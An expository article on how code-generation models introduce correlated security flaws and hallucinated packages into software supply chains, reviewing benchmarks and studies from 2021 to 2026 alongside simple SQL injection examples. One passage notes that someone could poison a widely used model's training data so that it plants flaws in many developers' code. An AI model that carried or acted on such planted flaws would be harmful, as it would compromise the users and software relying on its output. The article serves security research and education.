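# Code generation models and correlated insecurity in software supply chains

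## How generated code enters the software supply chain

A code model is a language model that people use to write or edit code. Early code models worked inside a programmer's editor and completed lines the programmer had started. As of late 2026, code models write a large part of the world's new software, and many also run commands and install components.

Like human programmers, code models sometimes write insecure code. They also sometimes refer to components that don't exist. Because many developers use the same few models, the same mistake can appear in many independently written programs. How much this matters depends on how software is built, and modern software is built mostly from other people's components. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services that go into it.

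### Packages, registries and installation

Most programs use packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other people have published. For example, a programmer whose program needs to read a spreadsheet or send an email usually installs a package to do it. That package becomes a dependency of the program. Packages have their own dependencies, so a project that lists ten may install hundreds, most of which its developers have never heard of.

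A registry is a public site from which people install packages by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes these sites as hosting millions of packages, with anonymous uploads and no rigorous oversight. Names are given out roughly first come, first served. Anyone with a free account may publish under an untaken name, except for some that the registry reserves or considers too close to an existing one. Registries developed as a way for volunteers to share their work, and having a person check every new name would have slowed that down and required staff. Because publishing is so open, users can learn very little from a package's name about who is behind it.

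When a developer types an install command followed by a package name, the installer looks up the package in the registry, picks a version, reads the list of other packages it needs, and repeats the process for each of them. Then it downloads and unpacks everything. For more than fifteen years, npm also ran any scripts that the packages included to run before or after installation (Rojas, 2026, *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines*). A malicious package could therefore run code during installation, before anyone had used the package.

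That changed in July 2026, when version 12 of npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Developers approve the packages they trust, and npm saves the approvals in a project file. The change blocks unapproved install scripts only for users who have upgraded, and the package's own code still runs as soon as the developer's program loads it.

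A code model can affect this chain through the code it writes, which may go into a single application or into a package that thousands of applications install. It can also affect the chain through the packages it picks, because whoever controls those packages can run code in the finished program.

### How a code model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which the model's developer adjusts during training until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of existing text and code.

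The model generates package names from statistical patterns in what tends to follow words like "install" or "import". It does not look the names up, and it contains no list of the packages on PyPI. Package names are easy to get wrong this way because they follow conventions. For example, many add-ons for Flask, a Python framework for building websites, are named "flask-" plus a word for what they do, such as the real package flask-login. A model that has learned this convention can complete "flask-" with a plausible word for the task, whether or not anyone has published that package. A reference to a package that does not exist is called a package hallucination.

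Spracklen and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the probabilistic way in which models generate text, including errors from random sampling. Randomness can't fully explain them, because an invented name with a high probability will recur across runs and for other people who make similar requests. Everyone who uses the same version of a model draws on the same learned probabilities, so their errors have a common source, although they won't all get the same output because their prompts and surrounding code differ.

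Insecure code has a similar origin. Models learn from huge collections of public code. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Code in the Wild* that these collections inevitably include old code with security flaws, which a model may then reproduce.

The effect of a mistake depends on the tool. An autocomplete tool only proposes text, so if it proposes a package that doesn't exist, the programmer gets an error message when trying to install it. A coding agent is a code model that can also run commands, fetch files and install software by itself, so it can name a package and install it without a person checking it. It can also check the registry first, or read the error message and try something else. But if someone has meanwhile registered the invented name (a practice called slopsquatting), the install succeeds and there is no error message. Spracklen and colleagues considered a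 written-out install command the most dangerous form of hallucination, because a user who followed it would download the malware at once, but an agent can run such a command without the user doing anything.

Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the project, though often nobody does. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) checked 268 agent pull requests that projects had accepted in late July or August 2026. It found that 56% had been accepted without review by any human other than the author, even though the sample excluded small personal projects, where people routinely accept their own changes. The sample is small, and the rate varied widely between agents.

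### Weaknesses and static analysis

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as handing over other people's data. Security researchers sort the underlying mistakes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue that numbers each type. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products, so one CWE type may have thousands of CVE entries.

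CWE-89, SQL injection, is among the best known. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a website looks up a user by the name that a visitor has typed in. In Python, an insecure version looks like this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The program glues the visitor's text into the middle of a command. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database takes the mark as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as part of the command, so a visitor can change what the command does. The safe form keeps the two apart:

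```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder in a fixed command. The database receives the name separately and treats it as data, whatever characters it contains. Both versions give the same result for an ordinary name, so testing whether the program works will not reveal the difference.

Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code for suspicious patterns without running it, can trace the visitor's text from the web form to the database command and flag the first version as CWE-89. It can do this across millions of lines, and most large studies of generated code rely on it in some form. Wang and colleagues, for instance, labelled their code samples by CWE type with CodeQL, a widely used static-analysis tool, and a language model as judge.

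A finding from such a tool does not prove that an attacker can exploit the code. The name in the example might come from a fixed list inside the program rather than from a visitor, an earlier step might already reject dangerous characters, or the line might never run. Static analysis also misses vulnerabilities, especially those caused by missing code. If a page shows any customer's invoice to any other customer because nobody wrote a permission check, each line may still look normal. A count of findings is therefore a count of suspicious patterns, which can be higher or lower than the number of real vulnerabilities.

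### How much new code models write

Nobody has measured the share for the whole software industry. What exists is a set of partial figures that measure different things.

The most widely reported figure comes from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. According to the company's annual report, as covered in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in one month. GitHub counted only those in which it could detect an agent, so the true number is probably higher. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) notes that GitHub did not count lines of code. A pull request may change one line or ten thousand, and a human may have rewritten the agent's draft before it went in.

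The best recent estimate of the share of code written with AI comes from a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains. Between May and July 2026, it asked more than 15,000 professional developers how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, developers reported that agents wrote about 47% entirely, that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI assistance, and that they wrote 27% by hand (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). These add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges such as "21%–40%" and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. JetBrains weighted the answers to resemble the world's developers, but they are still developers' impressions of their own work.

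Other self-reports fall on both sides of that figure. Developers at more than 500 organisations told the software-measurement company DX in early 2026 that AI had written about 30% of the code they merged. Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), but Google builds such models and is not a typical employer.

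Counts from public traces are much lower. Amplifying examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in late November 2026 and found traces of an agent in 17.8%. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits (saved changes) to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could identify less than 1% of them as machine-written. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) explains that many agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no trace, which accounts for part of the difference. But the RedMonk figure is low enough to suggest that the old, heavily used projects at the base of the supply chain take in less generated code than ordinary applications do.

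Wang and colleagues used a style-based detector on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and classed between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. These figures are unreliable because the detector was right only about 72% of the time on a test set that was half human and half machine code. Its scores imply that it mislabels roughly 29% of human-written files, so it would have reported a substantial AI share even in projects with no generated code.

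Together, the surveys suggest that by mid-2026 models were writing roughly a third to a half of new professional code outright and helping with much of the rest.

Most generated code comes from a few tools. Amplifying attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests, up to 30 November 2026, to 22 coding agents. Three of them account for 94%, and Anthropic's Claude Code alone for 83%. The 83% almost certainly overstates Claude Code's lead, because Claude Code signs its work by default, while much of what people write with its rivals appears under their own names. Amplifying also counts Claude Code mostly in commits and OpenAI's Codex in pull requests, each of which may hold many commits. In the JetBrains (2026) survey, which doesn't depend on signatures, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot and 16% used Codex. The market is still concentrated, but more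 than one product has a substantial share.

All of these figures count tools rather than models. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub launched a Copilot system that chooses a model, or a mix of models, for each step of a task. Two Copilot users may therefore receive code from different models, and users of two competing tools may receive code from the same model. The public figures can't show exactly how many models produce most new code, but the number is small compared with the millions of people who would otherwise have written it.

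### How often, and how much together

How often generated programs are flawed is a separate question from how far different programs share the same flaws, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose a hundred companies each run their own booking site, and ten of the sites have a serious flaw. If ten programmers made ten different mistakes, an attacker has to find each one separately, but if the same model wrote the same mistake into all ten sites, an attacker who finds it once can break into all of them. The rate of flawed sites is 10% in both cases, so a study that reports only the rate can't distinguish them. A model might even halve the rate and still leave attackers better off, if the five remaining flawed sites all have the same mistake.

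Correlated insecurity means flaws that occur together across separate programs more often than independent mistakes would. Common mistakes will sometimes coincide by chance, so recurrence, the reappearance of the same type of flaw in separate programs written by one model, is not enough to establish correlation. One also has to know how much overlap to expect without the model. Human programmers are not fully independent of each other either, because they learn from the same textbooks and copy the same examples.

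A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw or attack affects many of them. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that has planted only one variety of a crop. Software had monocultures long before code models. For example, a flaw in a popular package is a flaw in every program that includes it. But the package's maintainer can publish one repair, and other developers can use the package's name and version number to check whether they are affected. When a model writes the same flaw into a thousand unrelated programs, there is no common component to update and no list of affected programs, so each owner has to find and fix the flaw separately.

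## The 2021 GitHub Copilot experiment and later tests of insecure code

GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, in June 2021. The model behind it, OpenAI's Codex, was trained on public code from GitHub. That August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported the first systematic test of how secure Copilot's suggestions were. Later tests have used newer models, larger tasks and stricter checks, but most still give the model a task it can complete either safely or unsafely and record which it does.

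### How the Copilot experiment worked

The researchers started from an annual list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness, published by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. They left out seven types that their set-up couldn't test and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each scenario was a short, unfinished program in C or Python that an obvious completion might make vulnerable to the weakness being tested. In one SQL injection scenario, Copilot had to write the website code that removes a visitor's email address from a database.

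For each scenario, the researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions, put each one into the program, and threw out programs that didn't compile. They used the static-analysis tool CodeQL to check the rest for the one weakness that the scenario targeted, and read the code themselves where CodeQL couldn't detect it. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained that weakness and ignored any other flaws, so their figures probably understate how many programs had some security problem. They did not check whether the programs met the prompt's requirements.

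The 54 scenarios produced 1,084 programs, of which 44% were vulnerable. The rate was 50% in C and 38% in Python. A second experiment used 17 versions of an SQL injection prompt and produced 407 programs, 37% of them vulnerable. A third used 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and produced 198 programs, 28% of them vulnerable. Together, the three experiments used 89 scenarios and produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of them vulnerable.

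The researchers chose tasks in which a security mistake was easy to make. A lot of ordinary code offers no such opportunity, so the 40% figure can't be applied to everything Copilot wrote in 2021. The researchers also didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than people.

The share of vulnerable programs also varied greatly between tasks. All 21 programs for one C task that involved running a system command were vulnerable. So were all 24 for a task that used newly requested memory, because none checked whether the request had succeeded. None of the 18 programs for a task about redirecting web visitors had the targeted flaw.

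These differences affect how often programmers get the same flaw. If every suggestion had a 40% chance of being flawed, whatever the task, two programmers with the same task would both get the flaw 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). On the two C tasks above, any two of Copilot's suggestions both had the flaw. The experiment did not follow separate programmers, whose surrounding code would have differed, but it suggests that some tasks can give nearly everyone the same mistake even when the average rate of flaws is moderate.

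### How small changes to the prompt moved the result

In the second experiment, Pearce and colleagues took one prompt about removing an email address from a database and changed one thing at a time. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection.

Adding another database function to the same file had by far the largest effects. None of Copilot's 18 programs was vulnerable when that function was secure, but 17 of 18 were when it was insecure.

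Other changes should have made no difference to a programmer who understood the task. When words in the comments and function names were misspelled, 13 of 23 programs were vulnerable. Naming a well-known Python developer as the file's author gave 4 vulnerable programs out of 25, while naming Pearce gave 11 out of 24. Replacing "remove" with "delete" in a comment made Copilot's top suggestion vulnerable. Adding "in a secure manner" gave 10 vulnerable programs out of 25, more than with the original prompt. With so few programs per version, chance could account for many of these smaller differences, but it can't plausibly account for the difference between 0 and 17 out of 18.

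Pearce and colleagues attributed the sensitivity to the model predicting the most likely continuation of a piece of code, which is not always the best one. Insecure code tends to appear near other insecure code, so one insecure function makes the model more likely to generate another. A project with existing flaws could then gain new flaws of the same type each time someone used the tool.

More recent evidence conflicts with the Copilot result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 149 papers on the security of code models and ran new experiments on six models. They reportedly found that models rarely copied a single insecure example in the context, doing so at rates of 1.0 to 5.5%. The Copilot result comes from one type of flaw in one small file and a model from 2021, so it is weak evidence about how current models respond to insecure code around them.

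### Five years on, the same kind of test

The longest series of comparable results comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Its first report, in July 2025, covered more than 100 models and 80 coding tasks that could each be completed securely or insecurely. The models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

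The tasks are in Python, JavaScript, Java and C#, and the prompts don't mention security. The tasks target SQL injection, weak cryptography (such as scrambling passwords with an outdated method), cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so other visitors' browsers may run it as code. In log injection, a program writes unchecked text to its activity log, which lets a visitor forge entries.

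Little had changed a year later. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which announced the July 2026 edition, gave an average security pass rate of 56%. Nearly 100% of the code followed the syntax rules of its language, but Veracode doesn't report how much of it worked correctly, which is a much stricter requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest security pass rate, at 68%. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, against 51% for smaller ones, and models specialised for coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better than the rest, at 56% against 51%.

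The October 2026 edition tested 18 models, which scored 62% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. That is about one point above the best score from a year earlier, when Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. On a test of 80 tasks, one point is less than one task. Veracode (2026) nevertheless presented the 73% as a record, well above a "previous high of 68%", and as the first meaningful gain since 2025.

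The average has improved more than the best score, although part of the change may come from which models Veracode picked, since the July edition had only 11 new ones. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the two editions by type of flaw. The pass rate rose only from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection, from 87% to 87.4% for weak cryptography, and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore be in log injection, where models had passed only 12% of the time in July.

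A model that avoids SQL injection five times out of six can fail to prevent cross-site scripting almost as often as it succeeds against SQL injection. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) suggests that some safe coding practices are easy to learn as repeatable patterns, while others depend on how a visitor's text moves through a program. A model can use placeholders, the standard remedy for SQL injection, every time. To prevent cross-site scripting, it has to determine where a piece of text came from and where on the page it will end up.

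That is probably part of the answer, but the design of the tasks must matter too, because Copilot showed the opposite pattern in 2021. Of its programs for the three cross-site scripting scenarios, 81% were free of the flaw, compared with 42% for SQL injection. A score for one type of weakness can depend heavily on the tasks used, so pass rates from different tests aren't directly comparable.

Newer models are not always safer, even from the same developer. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 prompts covering nine weaknesses that Pearce and colleagues had also tested. Each model answered every prompt repeatedly, and two static-analysis tools scanned the first drafts. The tools flagged nothing in 54.4% of the drafts from Opus 4.8 and 46.9% of those from Sonnet 4.6, but only 34.8% of those from the newer Sonnet 5 and 30.6% of those from the small model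 Haiku 4.5. Some findings will be false alarms, but the tools and prompts were the same for all four models.

### Attacking programs that work

Tests like these can flag suspicious patterns that aren't exploitable, and they can pass code as secure when it does nothing useful. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems by having models write complete back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, and then attacking the code.

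The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 web frameworks in several programming languages, which gives 392 tasks. Each program first has to pass tests of whether it works. Then the researchers run exploits that security experts wrote for that application. For an online calculator, the functional test sends a short sum and checks the answer, while an exploit sends program code instead to see whether the server will run it. A successful exploit proves that the program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands every exploit may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

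OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for about 60% of the tasks. o3-mini had the highest share of programs that were both correct and secure, at 35%. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. But they do show that the flaws in generated code are often exploitable and not just false alarms from a scanner.

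### Agents in real projects

Most professional programming consists of changing large programs that other people wrote, rather than writing new applications from a specification. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on such changes with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real open-source Python projects that covers 79 CWE types.

The researchers built each task from a vulnerability that a project's developers had already fixed. They went back to the version just before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a reference solution averages 175 lines. Each project's own tests, which the researchers checked and sometimes revised, show whether the new version works and whether it avoids the old vulnerability.

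Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features most often when running in SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Its solutions worked for 57.0% of the tasks but were also secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In the same program, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, produced working solutions for 37.1% of the tasks and solutions that were also secure for 12.9%.

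One flaw was in the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's version accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but in some cases it responded too quickly, and the difference in timing could reveal which usernames existed. A programmer trying out the login page would not have noticed the flaw.

SusVibes includes a task only if human developers got its security wrong the first time, so the original programmers would have scored zero. These scores therefore show that agents often fail where people have failed, not that agents are less secure than people. The benchmark also checks only for the vulnerability in the project's history, so a solution that passes may contain a different one.

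Zhao and colleagues also found that the models had different weaknesses. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, handled cryptography relatively well, while Gemini 3 Pro was better at controlling who may access what. The comparison rests on small numbers of tasks, but if the pattern is real, programs written by different models would share fewer flaws than programs written by one model.

Endor Labs, another company that sells security tools, has since extended SusVibes to newer agents. Its version has 200 tasks from 108 projects and adds safeguards against cheating. The results below are from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, except for the last column, which is the secure figure divided by the working one.

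| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Secure share of working solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3 | 6.1 | 13 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5 | 16.8 | 22 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9 | 11.2 | 13 |
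| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April | 62.6 | 22.4 | 36 |

In the two Cursor rows, both models solved the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5 produced secure solutions more than twice as often, so one score is a poor guide to the other. The agent software also matters. GPT-5.5 solved far fewer tasks in Codex than in Cursor but produced almost as many secure solutions.

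These numbers don't exactly match the original study's. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 7.8% on security for Endor Labs and 11.8% for Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because of the safeguards or the different set of tasks. Endor Labs' results also stop at the end of May 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Veracode's test is the best available evidence for those models, but it uses much smaller tasks.

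### Why working code has improved more than secure code

From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, the share of working solutions rose by 28 percentage points and the share of secure ones by only 8. Most of the functional gain had already come with Opus 4.5. From there to Opus 4.8, security kept pace, rising by 6 points while function rose by 5. Differences that small could be chance, but together with Veracode's October results they suggest that security has begun to improve from a very low level. Most working solutions in these tests are still vulnerable.

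Part of the explanation is the insecure code in the training data. Code that doesn't work tends to get fixed quickly because users complain, but insecure code can work perfectly and stay in public projects for years. Wu and colleagues also cite published work on deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in a model's training data. If someone did this to a widely used model, the flaws could appear in the code of many unrelated developers.

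Another common explanation is that people rarely state security requirements. Someone who asks for a page that shows an invoice seldom adds that other customers must not see it, and both Veracode and Zhao and colleagues deliberately left such requirements out of their tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents working in large, unfamiliar projects often fail to write secure code even when warned. In SusVibes the agents received a general reminder to consider security, and even when the researchers told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

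The best explanation for the difference in pace is how developers train models after the initial learning from text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For code, automatic tests can provide the score. Wu and colleagues give the example of CodeRL, which rewards a model according to what happens when its program runs, and they note that most coding benchmarks also judge programs by whether they pass functional tests. Both database queries in the previous section would pass such a test, so training on it would make the model better at writing queries that work, without favouring the safe version over the unsafe one.

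Zhao and colleagues found some support for this when they compared two generations of Gemini. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models in the study solved, an average of 30.4% of the older model's solutions were secure across three agent programs, against 21.4% of the newer model's. The researchers concluded that current training for reasoning greatly improves function but is not enough for security. The comparison rests on few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 in any of the three programs, and the two models differ in many ways besides their rewards. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with functional tests alone and once with security tests added, but none of these studies did that.

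## 787,562 matched functions: is AI-written code less secure than human code?

The tests in the previous section show that models often write insecure code, but not whether people would have done better on the same tasks. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made this comparison using 787,562 functions from more than 34,000 public GitHub projects. They had three models write a new version of each function and scanned all the versions with the same tool.

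### How the researchers matched the functions

A function is a named piece of a program that does one job. Programmers often put a short description, called a docstring, at the top of it. For example:

```python
def read_report(name):
    """Return the contents of the named report."""
```

The researchers gave each model each function's docstring and the line with its name and inputs, and the model wrote the rest. The human versions came from existing research collections. The Python and Java collection dates from 2019, before code models were in wide use, so people almost certainly wrote nearly all of it. The C collection dates from 2023.

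DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, two Chinese models, wrote functions in Python, Java and C. The third model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, but the company's newer gpt-oss-20B for C.

The researchers scanned for security flaws with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that assigns each finding a CWE type and one of four severity levels. Below, "high-severity" refers to findings at the top two levels, "critical" and "error", which are for patterns that are clearly risky regardless of the surrounding code. The researchers did not test whether any of the functions worked.

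### Findings by language and model

The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the paper's totals and average lengths.

| Language | Author | Functions with a finding (%) | Total findings | Average lines per function | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 5.6 | 25,678 | 12.8 | 7 |
| Python | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0 | 40,035 | 6.8 | 21 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0 | 39,982 | 5.7 | 25 |
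| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 34,250 | 7.2 | 17 |
| Java | Human | 3.0 | 11,677 | 14.1 | 4 |
| Java | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 29,807 | 9.0 | 15 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 19.6 | 76,678 | 7.6 | 45 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.1 | 21,301 | 6.8 | 14 |
| C | Human | 8.9 | 58,061 | 26.4 | 8 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 9.4 | 48,222 | 14.5 | 12 |
| C | DeepSeek-Coder | 9.1 | 49,907 | 7.1 | 25 |
| C | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 36,973 | 12.5 | 11 |

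In Python and Java, every model wrote more functions with findings than the human programmers did. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-Coder had 6.5 times as many as humans in Java, while Qwen2.5-Coder had only 3% more in Python. (The paper's summary puts the range at 1.4 to 6.5 times, which leaves out that Qwen result.)

The findings in the models' code were also more serious. In Java, the human functions had 889 high-severity findings and Qwen's had 1,409. GPT-3.5 Turbo's had 7.3 times as many as the human functions, and DeepSeek-Coder's had 10.9 times as many. In Python, about half of the human findings were missing checks for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates at its lowest level. The models more often wrote code open to command injection, in which a program puts an outsider's text into an instruction to the operating system. Semgrep flagged this 2,243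 times in the human Python functions and 13,419 times in GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

DeepSeek-Coder's Java total probably makes its code look less secure than it is, because 62% of the findings are for writing sensitive information to log files or leaving debugging code in place. These weaknesses are real but often minor. Without them, DeepSeek-Coder would still have nearly five times as many findings as the human programmers.

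### Why C is different

In C, the human functions had the most high-severity findings, at 13,565. DeepSeek-Coder had 11,491, Qwen2.5-Coder 6,580 and gpt-oss-20B 5,941.

The main reason is that C leaves most memory management to the programmer, whereas Python and Java handle it automatically. If a C program copies 200 characters into a space reserved for 100, it overwrites whatever comes next, which may let an attacker take control of the program. This flaw, called a buffer overflow, accounts for half of all findings in the human C code. All three models had 23% to 51% fewer such findings than the humans.

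The models had more findings of other types. All three had more race conditions, in which a program checks something, such as a file, but someone else can change it before the program uses it. DeepSeek-Coder and gpt-oss-20B also had about twice as many command injections as the humans. Overall, the share of C functions with at least one finding was slightly higher for these two models than for humans. Only Qwen had a clearly lower share, but about 16% of its C outputs were empty or too malformed to analyse. Excluding failed outputs for both Qwen and the humans narrows the gap, to about 8.0% for Qwen and 9.3% for the humans.

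*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only Python and Java. It had the same security counts for those languages and concluded that human code was consistently the most secure. That conclusion no longer held when one more language was added, so a single figure for how much less secure AI code is would depend mostly on which languages and models were included.

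### Shorter functions have less room for flaws

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, and even shorter in C. A longer function has more places for something to go wrong, so counting flaws by function favours the models.

Counting by line makes every model look worse than the humans in all three languages, including C. It also removes most of the human disadvantage in high-severity C findings. The human code had about 1.8 such findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder and 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B, the only model that remained below the humans. DeepSeek-Coder's rates are probably too high, because the average length excludes the extra code it often wrote around the function.

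Which count is fairer depends on why the models' functions are shorter. A model that does the same job in half the lines looks worse than it should in a count by line, while one that does only half the job looks better than it should in a count by function. Improta and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that the missing lines handled errors, edge cases and input checks. That seems plausible, since the models often wrote functions that ignored some of their own inputs. But without tests of whether the functions worked, we can't tell how much of the difference in length is due to missing functionality.

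### What a docstring leaves out

The human programmers had much more information than the models, so the researchers go too far when they argue that any difference between the matched functions comes from who wrote them. From the description of `read_report` above, a model can't tell whether the name comes from a trusted colleague or a stranger on the web. If it comes from a stranger, the function has to make sure the name doesn't lead to a private file elsewhere on the computer. The original programmer could see the rest of the project and may have known that another function had already checked the name.

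Developers may also have reviewed and repaired the human code over several years, since it came from published projects, many of them popular. The models produced one draft without seeing the project or running anything, which is not how people use coding agents in 2026.

Missing information can't explain everything, though. Semgrep flagged this kind of file access 3,738 times in DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions, 2,886 times in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 14 times in the human ones. Qwen2.5-Coder worked from the same descriptions as the other two models and had only 4 such findings.

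The models are also old. Cotroneo and colleagues date the GPT-3.5 Turbo functions to April 2023. They also used compressed versions of DeepSeek-Coder, released in late 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder, released in 2024. When they gave the newer gpt-oss-20B a sample of 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java tasks, it wrote fewer vulnerable functions than GPT-3.5 Turbo had. The main results therefore probably overstate how often current models write insecure code in those two languages.

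### Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 difficult tasks

To see whether a newer model had the same problems, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks, 200 per language. The tasks came from CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks they had built from the main study. A task qualified for CQBench if at least two of the three older models each had three or more findings in their code for it and shared at least one type of problem. The findings could be security problems or ordinary defects, such as unused variables.

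Claude's functions had security findings on 30.2% of the tasks, against 22.7% for the human versions.

| Language | Human, all functions (%) | Human, CQBench sample (%) | Claude, CQBench sample (%) | Human, high-severity (%) | Claude, high-severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Java | 3.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 8.9 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

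The high-severity columns also refer to the CQBench sample. Only the Python differences are clearly larger than chance would produce. The overall difference in C is borderline, and the one in Java could easily be due to chance.

The first two columns show that the human programmers' rate of flawed functions is about three to four and a half times as high on the selected tasks as on the full collection. The figures for the selected tasks therefore can't serve as a base rate, meaning the share of flawed functions in ordinary work. Claude's rate on ordinary functions is probably much lower than 30%, but the researchers didn't measure it.

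Even the comparison between Claude and the humans may be biased, because the researchers chose tasks that other models, rather than people, had done badly on. If Claude shares some of those models' habits, this selection puts it at a disadvantage.

In this test, Claude's Python functions were on average 98.7% as long as the human ones, so missing lines can't account for the difference in Python. The additional findings in Claude's Python code included many command injections (26, against 8 in the human versions), which the older models also produced too often.

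### Earlier studies of people using assistants

In the matched comparison, nobody read or corrected the models' code. Three studies from 2022 involved human programmers more directly and reached quite different conclusions.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. They randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on Codex, the model behind the original Copilot. The other 14 worked without it, though everyone could search the web.

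People with the assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed. When encrypting text, 21% of them wrote a secure answer, compared with 43% of the control group. When signing a message, 3% did, compared with 21% of the control group. On the signing task, the assistant often suggested code libraries whose documentation included warnings that they were insecure. One participant added a missing line to such a suggestion, checked that the program ran, and submitted it.

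On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among people who used the assistant, those who trusted it most tended to give the least secure answers.

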